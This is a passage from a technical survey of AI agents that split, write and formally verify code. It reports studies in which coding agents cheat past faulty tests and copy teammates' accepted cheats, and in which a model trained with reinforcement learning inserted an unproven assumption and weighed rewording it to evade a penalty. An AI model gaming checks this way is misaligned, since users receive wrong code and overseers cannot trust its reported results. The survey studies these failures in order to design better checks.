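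Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's code, and an automatic label marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example caused only part of the increase. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment separated the two effects by controlling how many accepted cheats were in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record with none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test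 in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed code still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the record shows them a method that passes when no honest method does. The second explanation would account for why rejected cheats also spread.

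After a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already had.

Cheating also carried over to new work, though not always. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

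### What this means for an orchestrator with a weak check

The formula for r, the chance that an accepted part is right, assumes that attempts are independent and that a, the rate at which the check accepts wrong work, is fixed. Vaid's results violate both assumptions. One accepted cheat changes what later agents submit, and their submissions exploit a known weakness in the check. Suppose ten agents face the same faulty test. If each works alone and cheats 7% of the time, the orchestrator should expect fewer than one cheat. If it accepts one cheat and shows it to the other nine agents, who then cheat 94% of the time, it should expect about eight more.

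A faulty test also rejects every correct program, so b, the rate at which the check rejects correct work, equals 1. The formula then gives r = 0, meaning that everything the orchestrator accepts is wrong, however capable the agents are. An orchestrator should therefore let agents report a faulty check, and treat such a report as a reason to examine the check rather than as another failed attempt.

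Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and sending warnings to the team before that point. Removing rejected code from the shared record might also help, but he leaves that for future research. An orchestrator could go further and show agents only the contracts of their teammates' parts, so they could fit their code to the interface without seeing how anyone else passed the check.

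How often this happens in practice is unknown. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest program could pass. Proof would block the cheat in the bookings example, but a contract can be wrong, just as a test can. If no correct program satisfies the contract, an honest agent can't succeed.

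## Agents that prove a program piece by piece

Agents that work on separate parts of a program often discover a mismatch only when someone combines the parts. If every part has a machine-checked contract, a verifier can find the mismatch while the agents are still working. VERDICT, the system built by Lin and colleagues, does this for existing C code. Its agents write the contracts and loop invariants that Frama-C needs to prove that the code has no runtime errors, such as reading outside an array or dividing by zero.

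A small program with three functions shows the method. `swap` exchanges two entries of an array. `reverse` reverses the order of an array by calling `swap` on the outermost pair, then the next pair, and so on. `main` calls `reverse` on the array [1, 2, 3] and asserts that the result is [3, 2, 1]. The proof for `main` relies on the contract of `reverse`, and the proof for `reverse` relies on the contract of `swap`.

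Earlier tools work bottom-up for this reason. They finish `swap`, then `reverse`, then `main`, and can't start a function until the ones it calls are done. By the time such a tool reaches `main`, it has already fixed the contract of `reverse`. If that contract is true but too weak for `main`, the tool can't strengthen it without starting again.

### How VERDICT settles conflicts between contracts

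VERDICT gives each function its own agent, and the agents start at the same time, up to a limit on how many can run at once. Suppose the agent for `reverse` needs a contract for `swap` that no agent has published yet. It reads the code of `swap`, writes an assumed contract, uses that contract to prove `reverse`, and then publishes the contract of `reverse`. Only a function's own agent may change its contract, so two callers can't rewrite it in incompatible ways.

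The published contract of `swap` may differ from the assumed one. When an agent publishes a function's contract, a Supply event goes up to the agents of the functions that call that function, and they recheck the affected proofs. When an agent needs a property that a called function's contract doesn't offer, it first checks that the property would be enough for its own proof, then sends a Demand event down to the agent that owns the contract.

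Lin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict and plant each of them in the example:

- The called function promises too little. The contract of `reverse` has the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies, so the agent for `main` can't prove that the array is now [3, 2, 1]. It sends a Demand for a postcondition that describes the reversed array.
- The called function requires too much. The contract of `swap` requires the first position to be no smaller than the second. In an array of three entries, `reverse` calls `swap` on positions 0 and 2, which breaks the rule. The agent for `reverse` sends a Demand to drop the requirement, which the code of `swap` doesn't need.
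- The caller requires too little. The contract of `reverse` says only that the length isn't negative, so its agent can't prove that the positions it passes to `swap` exist. `swap` really does need them to exist. The agent for `reverse` therefore has to strengthen its own precondition, and a Supply event tells the agent for `main` to check that its array is long enough.

One repair can cause another. To prove the stronger postcondition, the agent for `reverse` may need `swap` to guarantee that it leaves the other entries unchanged, which leads to a further Demand. A function that accepts a Demand may also need a stricter precondition, which sends a Supply event up to all its callers. An agent first tries to fix the problem within its own function, for example with a better loop invariant, before involving other agents.

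This exchange could go on forever, so each agent has a budget of 24 rounds of work in the main experiments, and each round has a time limit. For a program with 210 functions, that allows at most 5,040 rounds. VERDICT stops earlier if every agent is idle or out of budget and no events are waiting.

An agent can stop before its proof is complete. It has converged only if it is idle, Frama-C has proved every obligation the agent tracks, and no events are waiting for it. By the soundness statement, if all the agents for a group of functions have converged, the group's proof goals hold whenever the preconditions of its entry functions hold. The group must also contain every function its members call, because otherwise a proof could rely on a false contract outside the group.

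The condition on entry functions matters because an agent can often get rid of a difficult goal by adding a precondition. The callers must then establish it, and their agents may add preconditions of their own, until the requirement reaches the entry functions. A parser's entry function can reasonably require a valid block of memory, but if it requires an empty input, the proof is almost useless because it covers no other input. Someone should read the entry functions' preconditions even if nobody reads the rest.

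Functions that call each other have contracts that depend on each other, so bottom-up tools can't put them in order. In VERDICT, the agents for these functions exchange events until the contracts agree. As an earlier section explained, such circular reasoning can prove safety properties, such as the absence of runtime errors, but it can't prove that the calls ever end.

### Results on 15 C programs

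Lin and colleagues compared VERDICT with two bottom-up tools, PREGUSS and SpecSyn, on 15 C programs with between 7 and 210 functions. All three tools used Claude Opus 4.5. The largest program is a parser for X.509 certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. It has 20,423 lines after Frama-C's preprocessing, and its chains of calls are up to 16 levels deep. The table gives the percentage of goals that Frama-C proved. The times are for the X.509 parser.

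| Tool | Runtime-error goals, all programs | Specification goals, all programs | Runtime-error goals, X.509 | Specification goals, X.509 | Minutes, X.509 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 99.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 339 |
| PREGUSS | 89.8 | 75.3 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 4,209 |
| SpecSyn | 72.5 | 84.7 | 23.5 | 45.8 | 1,063 |

On the full parser, VERDICT took under six hours and PREGUSS almost three days. Experts had previously needed months to verify the parser by hand. VERDICT's advantage over PREGUSS was much smaller on small programs with few levels of calls, and on one of them PREGUSS finished in three minutes while VERDICT took eight.

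The columns for runtime errors are the better comparison because Frama-C generates those goals from the code. The specification goals come from contracts and invariants that each tool wrote, and weaker contracts produce easier goals.

VERDICT was faster than PREGUSS but cost 2.7 times as much on the full parser with Opus 4.5, and 3.1 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cost ratio was higher on smaller programs.

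Adding agents made VERDICT faster, but not in proportion to their number. On six of the programs, running 32 agents at once instead of one made it 4.9 times faster on average. On a 53-function module of the parser, the time fell from 150 minutes to 21, a factor of seven. The first round of work alone was 19 times faster, taking about 8 minutes, and the agents spent the other 13 settling conflicts between contracts. When one agent runs at a time, most contracts are written before they are needed, but 32 agents have to guess more of them, and more of the guesses turn out wrong. Lin and colleagues suggest giving a group of closely connected functions to one agent, which fits the evidence from the experiments on coding teams.

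They also removed each mechanism in turn, in a single trial per model. On two modules with deep chains of calls, removing Demand events lowered the share of specification goals proved from 99.7% to 81% with Opus and 84% with Sonnet. Removing assumed contracts kept the share above 99% but slowed the work and raised the number of Demand events from 28 to 49 with Opus and from 11 to 48 with Sonnet. On programs with few levels of calls, neither change made much difference.

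All three tools divide the program by function, so these experiments compare ways of coordinating the split. They don't test how well one agent would do with the whole program.

### Why 100% of runtime-error goals is not a complete proof

Frama-C checks each function separately and assumes that every function called inside it meets its contract. Suppose `find` searches an array for a value and returns its position, and under its contract that position is always inside the array. If a caller then reads the entry at that position, Frama-C uses the contract to prove that the read is safe. But if `find` returns −1 when the value is missing, the contract is false, and the program will read outside the array. Frama-C would report the caller's runtime-error goal as proven and the specification goal in `find` as unproven.

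Preconditions cause the same problem in the other direction. Frama-C can prove that the memory accesses inside `swap` are safe if the two positions exist. Proving that `reverse` passes positions that exist is a separate goal, which the evaluation counts as a specification goal.

Lin and colleagues define a goal as proved only when everything it depends on is also proved. But their percentages apparently count each goal by itself, and they describe the parser result as the "near-complete absence of runtime errors". Because 9.4% of specification goals are still open, some agents can't have converged, so the soundness statement doesn't cover the whole parser. The open goals may be harmless, since some may be true but too hard for the solvers to prove within the 30-second limit, and others may not affect any runtime-error goal. To find out, someone would have to trace which proofs depend on them.

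Even a complete proof would leave the parser's main job unchecked. A parser that rejected every certificate would have no runtime errors either.

### Splitting from the goal downwards

When a bottom-up tool proves a contract, the contract is true of the code but may be useless to the caller. An agent that works top-down starts from the final goal and proposes smaller claims that together imply it. These claims are useful if they are true, but some may be false.

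| | Bottom-up | Parallel, as in VERDICT | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Functions that call no others | All functions at once | The final goal |
| Known about a new contract or claim | It is true of the code | Nothing, until its owner confirms it | It helps to prove the goal |
| Typical failure | It is too weak for the caller | Revisions spread along chains of calls | It is false, or as hard to prove as the goal |

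Only top-down splitting works for a program that doesn't exist yet, because the other two methods derive the contracts from existing code. But most top-down systems so far split the proof of a theorem that someone has already stated.

Turing Agent, which Chen and colleagues built for research mathematics, splits a goal into smaller claims and accepts only splits that Lean has verified. Agents can then work on separate claims in parallel and split them again, and proving all the smaller claims completes the proof of the original goal. In its longest published case, about how quickly a random logic puzzle becomes unsolvable, the finished development contained 108 proven auxiliary claims.

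The check ensures that a split is valid, but not that it is good. Turing Agent proved some claims that its final proofs never used. In another case, it planned eight subgoals before finding that a theorem in the existing library covered the whole argument.

Chen and colleagues also compared Turing Agent with general coding agents on 248 theorems. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Turing Agent proved 82.7% and Claude Code 86.7%. With GLM-5.3, Turing Agent led by 2.4 percentage points. Checked splitting gave no clear advantage here, perhaps because the benchmark supplied helper lemmas (smaller theorems used in the proof), so people had already done part of the splitting. The systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the split.

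### Rejecting false lemmas

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch lemmas that would help prove the goal but are false. The system receives a finished program with its contract and has to prove in Lean that the program satisfies it. Any split of the proof into lemmas must pass two tests. Lean first has to confirm that the lemmas imply the goal, and a tool called quickcheck then tries each lemma on random inputs to look for a counterexample.

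The bookings program shows why both tests matter. Its proof used the fact that in a list of non-empty bookings sorted by start time, any clash implies a clash between neighbours. Suppose an agent proposes the same lemma but leaves out the word "sorted". The first test accepts this lemma because it also covers sorted lists and so still implies the goal. Quickcheck would probably soon find an unsorted list like [9,12), [13,14), [10,11), where two bookings clash but no neighbours do. Without that test, agents could spend hours trying to prove a false lemma.

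Splits that pass both tests receive a score for how much they simplify the goal. The difficulty d of a statement is the number of operators in it, such as "and", "for all" or "+". The score for splitting a goal G into lemmas L₁ to Lₖ is

$$S = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\; 0\right), \qquad \bar d = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\,d(L_i)/T}$$

When the setting T is small, d̄ is close to the difficulty of the hardest lemma. In one of the paper's examples, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. With T = 1, d̄ is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. An agent that restates the goal as its only lemma passes both tests but scores zero.

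Across three benchmarks, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed splits because the lemmas didn't imply the goal. Quickcheck refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of complete runs. An orchestrator that accepted a model's plan without such tests would often assign agents parts that are impossible to finish or that don't complete the whole task when combined.

On Verina, a set of 189 introductory programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% when it wrote whole proofs. The rate was 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro split the goals into lemmas and Gemini proved them. A small model that Li and colleagues had trained for both jobs reached 68.8%. Splitting also raised the rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that wasn't involved in the training, from 20.1% to 44.9%.

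Part of the trained system's advantage over models that wrote whole proofs comes from making more attempts. It solved only 29.1% of the tasks in a single run and needed 32 runs to reach 68.8%. Each run could also include up to 128 rounds of splitting and 128 rounds of repairing proofs with Lean's error messages, while the whole-proof models had 128 independent tries and no such feedback. The best evidence that splitting itself helps is that the success rates of whole-proof systems soon levelled off with more tries.

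### Splitting without repair

Tan's (2026) thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, separates repair from splitting more clearly. It tests a system that first tries to prove a Lean theorem directly. If that fails, the system writes a proof sketch with gaps for intermediate claims and treats each gap as a new theorem, which it can split again. Lean then checks the recombined proof.

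The system proved three claims about a program that joins two arrays: the result has the right length, the first array's entries are in place, and so are the second's. Direct attempts at this task had failed.

The table shows results for 26 tasks that a simpler prover had failed in an earlier run. All the versions used GPT-5.3 Codex. "Repair" means revising a failed proof using Lean's error messages.

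| Version | Tasks solved | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting, up to five repairs | 12 | 159 | $19 |
| One level of splitting, no strong repair | 7 | 4,204 | $58 |
| One level of splitting, with repair | 14 | 4,945 | $98 |
| Repeated splitting, little effective repair | 11 | 5,962 | $102 |
| Repeated splitting, larger budget | 15 | 8,775 | $154 |
| Repeated splitting and repair, with search tools for subgoals | 17 | 3,194 | $44 |
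| The same without the tools, with a model that reviews progress | 18 | 3,231 | $133 |

Splitting without a strong repair loop solved fewer tasks than repair without splitting, although it used 26 times as many model calls. Repeated splitting with little effective repair raised the number of tasks solved from 7 to 11, but repair without splitting solved 12. The most successful versions repaired failed parts and stopped working on hopeless ones.

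The best version solved six more tasks than direct repair but cost seven times as much. Direct repair ended after five repairs, so a longer run might have solved some of those six. With only 26 tasks, small differences between versions could be due to chance.

The gain disappeared on harder material. Tan built Dalek-Bench from a project that verifies a cryptography library written in Rust. On 30 of its tasks, a direct approach with Lean tools solved five and the splitting system solved two. The splitting system often used its budget on intermediate claims that did not lead to a proof.

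Splitting the work can also help by keeping each agent's working memory small. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe EasyProver, where an agent can start child agents to try other approaches or prove helper lemmas. Each child has its own memory and can start children too. A child may return a single lemma after dozens of failed steps, so the parent can use the result without reading how the child found it. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents.

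In EasyProver, a parent agent reads what its children return, which may be a proof, a counterexample or a partial result, and decides what to try next. Only the finished proof has to pass Lean's check, so the splits don't have to be verified. With Anthropic's Fable 5, a much newer model than those in the other Verina tests, EasyProver settled all 189 Verina tasks by proof or refutation. That suggests a capable model can manage without a formal check on each split, since a bad split wastes time but can't lead to the acceptance of a false proof. The result doesn't separate the child agents' contribution from the model's.

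### When the code can change as well

A failed proof sometimes means that the program needs to change. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes the program, its loop invariants and the proof together. The system targets imperative programs, which change variables and arrays as they run. An agent writes a first version, and a tool turns it into verification conditions, the logical statements that must hold for the program to meet its contract. A solver proves the easy conditions, and separate agents work on the rest in parallel in Lean.

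An agent can return a proof, give up, or report that its condition is unprovable and ask for a change to the program. If any agent asks for a change, another agent revises the code or its invariants, and the tool generates new conditions. To avoid redoing every proof, WybeCoder names each condition after the invariant it comes from. Suppose the loop in `scan` has an invariant called `answer`, and an agent has proved that every round preserves it. Another agent then asks for an extra invariant about the position in the list. After the revision, WybeCoder can try the old proof on the new condition with the same name. If the change has invalidated the proof, Lean will reject it.

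Gloeckle and colleagues compared this with a simpler arrangement where up to 16 agents each attempted the whole task independently for up to 32 turns. The split version could use 128 agents with 8 turns each, which is twice as many turns in total. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on Verina and on Clever, a similar benchmark, both adapted for imperative programs.

| Model | Verina, whole task | Verina, split | Clever, whole task | Clever, split |
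|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

On tasks of this size, splitting helped only Gemini, and only slightly. For the other three models, independent attempts at the whole task did better on both benchmarks with half the turns. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing splitting with more attempts.

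Splitting did let a single attempt use more computation. With GPT-5 on Clever, one split attempt kept improving until about 1,200 model calls, after which running two attempts was better. For an agent working on the whole task, two attempts were better after 22 calls. This difference could matter for programs too hard to prove in a few dozen steps.

Sorting algorithms gave a small test of this. The models often managed simple ones, such as insertion sort, but failed when asked to write and prove heapsort, quicksort or mergesort in one piece. Gloeckle and colleagues then divided each of the three into sub-routines by hand and wrote a contract for each sub-routine. With Opus 4.5, WybeCoder completed heapsort using 357 agents, but it did not prove the hardest sub-routine of either quicksort or mergesort. WybeCoder itself split the work only within the sub-routines. An orchestrator that starts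 from a user's request would have to choose the sub-routines and write their contracts itself.

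## How often agents produce code that a verifier accepts

Published success rates for verified code range from under 7% to 100%, largely because benchmarks leave different amounts of the work to the agent. For the `scan` function from the bookings example, the three usual versions of the job would be:

- Proof hints: the agent receives the finished code and its contract, and adds the loop invariant and anything else the verifier needs.
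- Code and proof: the agent receives the contract and writes both the function and the hints.
- Everything from words: the agent receives "report a clash between bookings" and writes the contract, the function and the hints.

### Proof hints for finished code

DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs with their invariants and assertions removed, which the agent has to restore. The 2024 DafnyBench paper reported a best result of 68%. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that raised this to 92.7%, or 725 programs, by repairing its failed attempts.

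In each round, a model proposes a complete file. Ordinary code then checks that the original preconditions and postconditions are still there, and that the file doesn't use Dafny's ways to skip a proof, such as `assume`. Next, Dafny tries to verify the file. Finally, a second model looks for tricks the fixed rules miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. If any step fails, the first model tries again with the error messages, its previous attempt and a running summary of lessons from earlier rounds.

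AxDafny allows up to 20 rounds, but most of the gain came in the first five. A single attempt with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, verified 68.5% of the programs. With GPT-5.5, the loop raised the rate from 54.6% to 88.9%.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) has harder proofs. It contains 1,006 competition problems with Rust solutions, contracts for the Verus verifier and complete proofs. The median solution has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof. The best model, GPT-5.5, found an accepted proof on its first attempt for only 13.8% of the problems. On a sample of 200 problems, it found accepted proofs for 20.5% with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair using Verus's error messages.

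Five months later, agents completed this part of the benchmark. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the code and contracts into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The agents could run Lean freely and submit each proof up to 40 times, but Lean accepted 71% of the proofs on the first submission. The result depends on the 1,007 translated contracts. Tests confirmed 658 of them, and an agent reviewed the rest, though it only sampled some groups.

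Extra attempts explain only part of the improvement. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Opus may have seen those proofs in training, because they had been public since May, but it can't have memorised Lean proofs of the theorems, because nobody had published any.

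Cheaper models can do much of this work too. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten theorems in a sample at medium effort or higher, and medium effort cost about 50 cents per theorem. The older Haiku 4.5 proved none of them.

### Code and proof for a given contract

Breen and colleagues also translated 250 competition problems into Dafny. The agent received each problem in words, along with a Dafny contract, and had to write a program that Dafny could verify. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of the problems in a single attempt, and AxDafny solved 56.4%. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones.

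Breen and colleagues compiled the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems to Python and ran the original competition's tests on them. Only 38 passed. Another 83 were too slow and 6 ran out of memory, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. Part of the slowness comes from how Dafny translates sets and maps into Python. The rest comes from the contracts, which specify the right answer but don't limit running time.

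The bookings contract has the same gap. A program that compares every pair of bookings satisfies it, but is far slower on long lists than `sort` and `scan`. The pairwise program is also easier to prove correct, because the proof doesn't need the theorem about neighbours, so an agent that aims only to satisfy the verifier has good reason to choose it.

*P³* (2026) deals with this by telling agents in natural language which algorithm to use or how fast the code should be, although the verifier can't enforce these instructions. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) instead starts from a working version. Its agents look for a faster replacement for a function and prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. They produced 92 such replacements across 17 repositories, all faster when tested in isolation.

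### Equivalent programs can differ in how easy they are to verify

An agent that writes its own code can choose a version that is easier to prove correct. *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) measured how much this choice matters, using Why3, a verifier that passes its proof goals to solvers, as Dafny does. For each of 73 tasks, a model wrote four programs, one for each combination of arrays or lists with loops or recursion. All 292 programs passed their tests. Why3 verified 154 of them after up to two rounds of proof repair.

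Recursive programs were easier to verify than loops (84 of 146, compared with 70 of 146), while the choice between arrays and lists made little difference. A recursive `scan`, for example, would report a clash if the first two bookings clash or if the rest of the list contains one, which closely follows a natural definition of "two neighbours clash". A loop would instead need an invariant that summarises everything it has checked so far.

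At least one of the four versions passed for 49 tasks, and for 25 of those at least one failed. When a proof is stuck, an orchestrator could therefore ask for a different program instead of another proof attempt. The benefit may be small, because the recursive array version alone passed for 44 tasks and the other three added only five. The experiment also doesn't show whether the same effort spent on further repairs would have done as well, and 62 of the 138 unverified programs had just one goal left to prove.

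### Everything from words

VeriContest also tests the whole job on the same problems. The table shows the percentage that three models got right on their first attempt.

| Model | Contract from words | Code from words | Proof for given code and contract | All three from words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 97.5 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6 | 94.1 | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2 | 95.4 | 12.5 | 3.6 |

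The last column is low because the contract, the code and the proof must all be right for the same problem. Multiplying GPT-5.5's first three scores gives 7.7%, close to the 6.8% it achieved. The contract must also match one that experts have checked, so a weak contract doesn't count even with a valid proof. Xie and colleagues mostly test this match by running the contract's postcondition on right and wrong answers.

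Formal notation also makes it harder for models to write code. GPT-5.5 solved 97.5% of the problems when given a description in words, 77.4% when given only the Verus contract, and 84.5% when given both. Models often copied number types that exist only in Verus proofs into code that has to run.

Opus 5.5's later success with proofs shifts the difficulty from the proof to the contract. If every proof succeeded and nothing else changed, the same multiplication would give GPT-5.5 about 56%, and almost all the remaining failures would come from the contract. Nobody has tested this on VeriContest, because Serbanuta and colleagues started from the experts' contracts.

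The newest end-to-end result comes from an orchestrator of the kind that the first section described. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used seven agents based on Opus 4.7, including a planner that splits each problem into components and separate agents for contracts, code and proofs. On 687 LeetCode problems from VeriContest, 7.8% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 1.9% for single attempts by the same model and 5.5% for GPT-5.5. The orchestrator could repair its work and the single models could not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. (A later section covers the same paper's audit of verifier pass rates.)

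### Existing Rust programs

*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tests whether agents can prove that ordinary Rust programs meet their specifications. A tool translates each program into Lean mechanically, so no model can change its meaning. People wrote the specifications, and the agent has up to 100 tool calls to prove them. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73.0% of the 159 programs. GPT-6 Sol came next with 18.9%, and Opus 4.5, which is a year older than Opus 5.5, succeeded on 3.8%.

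Opus 5.5, which proved every VeriContest theorem, failed on more than a quarter of these programs. It proved 89.2% of the smaller ones but only 50.0% of the larger ones, whose specifications often involve named theorems from the research literature. It also had less room to experiment than in the VeriContest run.

Some agents failed because they didn't know the translation tool's library. Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a guide with useful lemmas and templates for proofs about loops, but no solutions. The number of programs it proved rose from 17 to 51. The guide didn't help with any of the 34 graph algorithms.

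These are self-contained algorithms, averaging 171 lines, rather than parts of a working system. The translation also replaces floating-point numbers with exact ones and many machine integers with integers of any size. An agent could therefore prove that (a + b)/2 is always halfway between a and b, even though a + b may be too large for the Rust program to store. Serbanuta and colleagues' translation treats such an overflow as a failure that the proof must rule out.

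### Bug reports from real repositories

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds specifications and proofs to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real Python bug reports described earlier. In one issue, part of a histogram runs off the edge of the plot. Its specification requires the plot's bounds to contain every point and touch the outermost point on each side.

Verifying everything that a fix depends on would take too long, so the benchmark states assumptions about the existing functions that the fix calls. For the histogram, it assumes that one function can return all the points in their original order. Programs test these assumptions on random and hand-picked inputs, but nobody proves them. For most of the work, the agent also has to write its fix both in a form that the verifier can check and as a patch to the real repository. Model judges decide whether the two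 versions match.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the project's hidden tests. Ranges cover three different verifiers.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| The bug report | 85.0 |
| The bug report and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6 |
| The bug report and the location of the fix | 88.2 |
| The bug report, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2 |

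A correct specification helped the agent even after accounting for the hint it gives about where to make the change, but having the agent write its own specification didn't help. Ma and colleagues had models audit specifications that Opus wrote from the bug reports, and only 56% passed. Most of the others were right about the functions they covered but left out behaviour that the issue required.

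This also explains a result that seems to contradict VeriContest. When Opus wrote its own specification, code and proof, 84.0% to 85.4% of its solutions passed the tests, verified and matched the patch. But the verifier only checked the code against Opus's own specification. About half the specifications for resolved issues failed the audit, so also requiring a sound specification would lower the rate to roughly 42%.

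The hidden tests also probably accepted many wrong patches. Another group of auditors searched for inputs on which an accepted patch behaved differently from the project's own fix. They found one for 26.8% of all 500 issues, or almost a third of the patches that had passed, though not every difference is necessarily a bug.

### Training against a verifier

Most of these systems use a verifier only to check a finished model's work. It can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, a model learns nothing from a task on which all its attempts fail. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit instead:

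$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here r_c is the share of proof obligations of kind c that the attempt satisfies, and w_c is that kind's weight. When the model writes the code, postconditions have a weight of 1, and safety conditions, such as staying within array bounds, have a weight of 0.5. An attempt that satisfies three of four postconditions and all the safety conditions would score (0.75 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.83. The obligations come from the original task, so a model can't raise its score by adding trivial ones.

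A complete proof earns a bonus that brings the score to between 2 and 3. Cheating scores less than an honest failure. Changing the specification scores between −1 and 0, and assuming something instead of proving it scores −2 or less. The penalties proved necessary. In one task with an impossible contract, the model inserted an assumption that Dafny accepted. After being penalized, it considered whether different wording would get past the check.

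The table shows results on held-out DafnyBench programs for an open model with 35 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Training | Proof hints (%) | Code and proof (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Partial credit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

The trained model does better when it also has to write the code, likely in part because it can choose code that is easier to prove. It also had help from a second model, trained only to add hints, which raised its score by 4.8 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.4% on hints and 97.6% on code and proof.

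On SWE-Proof, training raised the rate from 56.3% to 100% for code and proof, and from 3.1% to 68.8% for hints alone. The hints task is harder here partly because it leaves out the 243 issues that need no hints. The share of real issues that the model's patches resolved, which is more useful to developers, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without the second model, the improvement in this share was too small to distinguish from chance.

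All these gains may be slightly too high, because the test sets contained only 58 to 129 tasks and the researchers reported the version of each model that scored best on them. Some of the skill carries over to a language and a verifier that were both absent from training. On Rust programs checked with Verus, the rate for code and proof rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

### What the scores leave out

Agents achieved nearly every high score in this section using a specification that someone else had written and checked. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their result carries over to customers' code, where they have to write the specifications from scratch.

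The tasks are also limited to those that someone has already specified and, usually, proved. Xie and colleagues excluded problems that need floating-point numbers or certain data structures, and dropped any that an agent and then a human expert couldn't verify in about 40 minutes. Yu and Martins started with about 2,900 tasks and kept 73. An orchestrator that splits a new request can't select its tasks this way, and it may not be able to find proofs for some of them.

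Scores also go out of date within months. *AutoSpec*, which appeared in November 2026, still lists 67.8% as the best result on DafnyBench, five months after AxDafny reached 92.7%. It lists 3.2% for Verina, the set of 189 introductory tasks from the previous section, but *Eureka* (2026) reports that four agent systems have proved at least 84.7% of those tasks.

Benchmarks of whole repositories are newer, and partial scores on them are hard to interpret. In *Vero* (2026), agents write both the code and the proofs for Lean repositories, and a repository counts only if they prove every specification. A repository with 95% of its specifications proved may be nearly finished, or its code may violate the remaining 5%.

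## Turning a request into a specification

A user's request, unlike most benchmark tasks, comes without a specification, so the orchestrator has to write one. No one can formally prove that the specification matches the request, because a proof relates formal statements to each other and the request is informal.

### One word, two proofs

The bookings contract contains a choice that the user never made. The request was to "report a clash between bookings", and the planner assumed that a booking runs up to but not including its end time. On that reading, a meeting from 9 to 12 doesn't clash with one from 12 to 13. Another planner might include the end time, and then both meetings occupy the moment 12 and do clash. If booking j starts no earlier than booking i, the two readings amount to these tests:

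$$s_j < e_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_j \le e_i$$

A verifier will accept a correct program for either one. The proof that `scan` needs to compare only neighbours works for the second reading with one symbol changed:

$$s_i \;\le\; s_{i+1} \;\le\; s_j \;\le\; e_i$$

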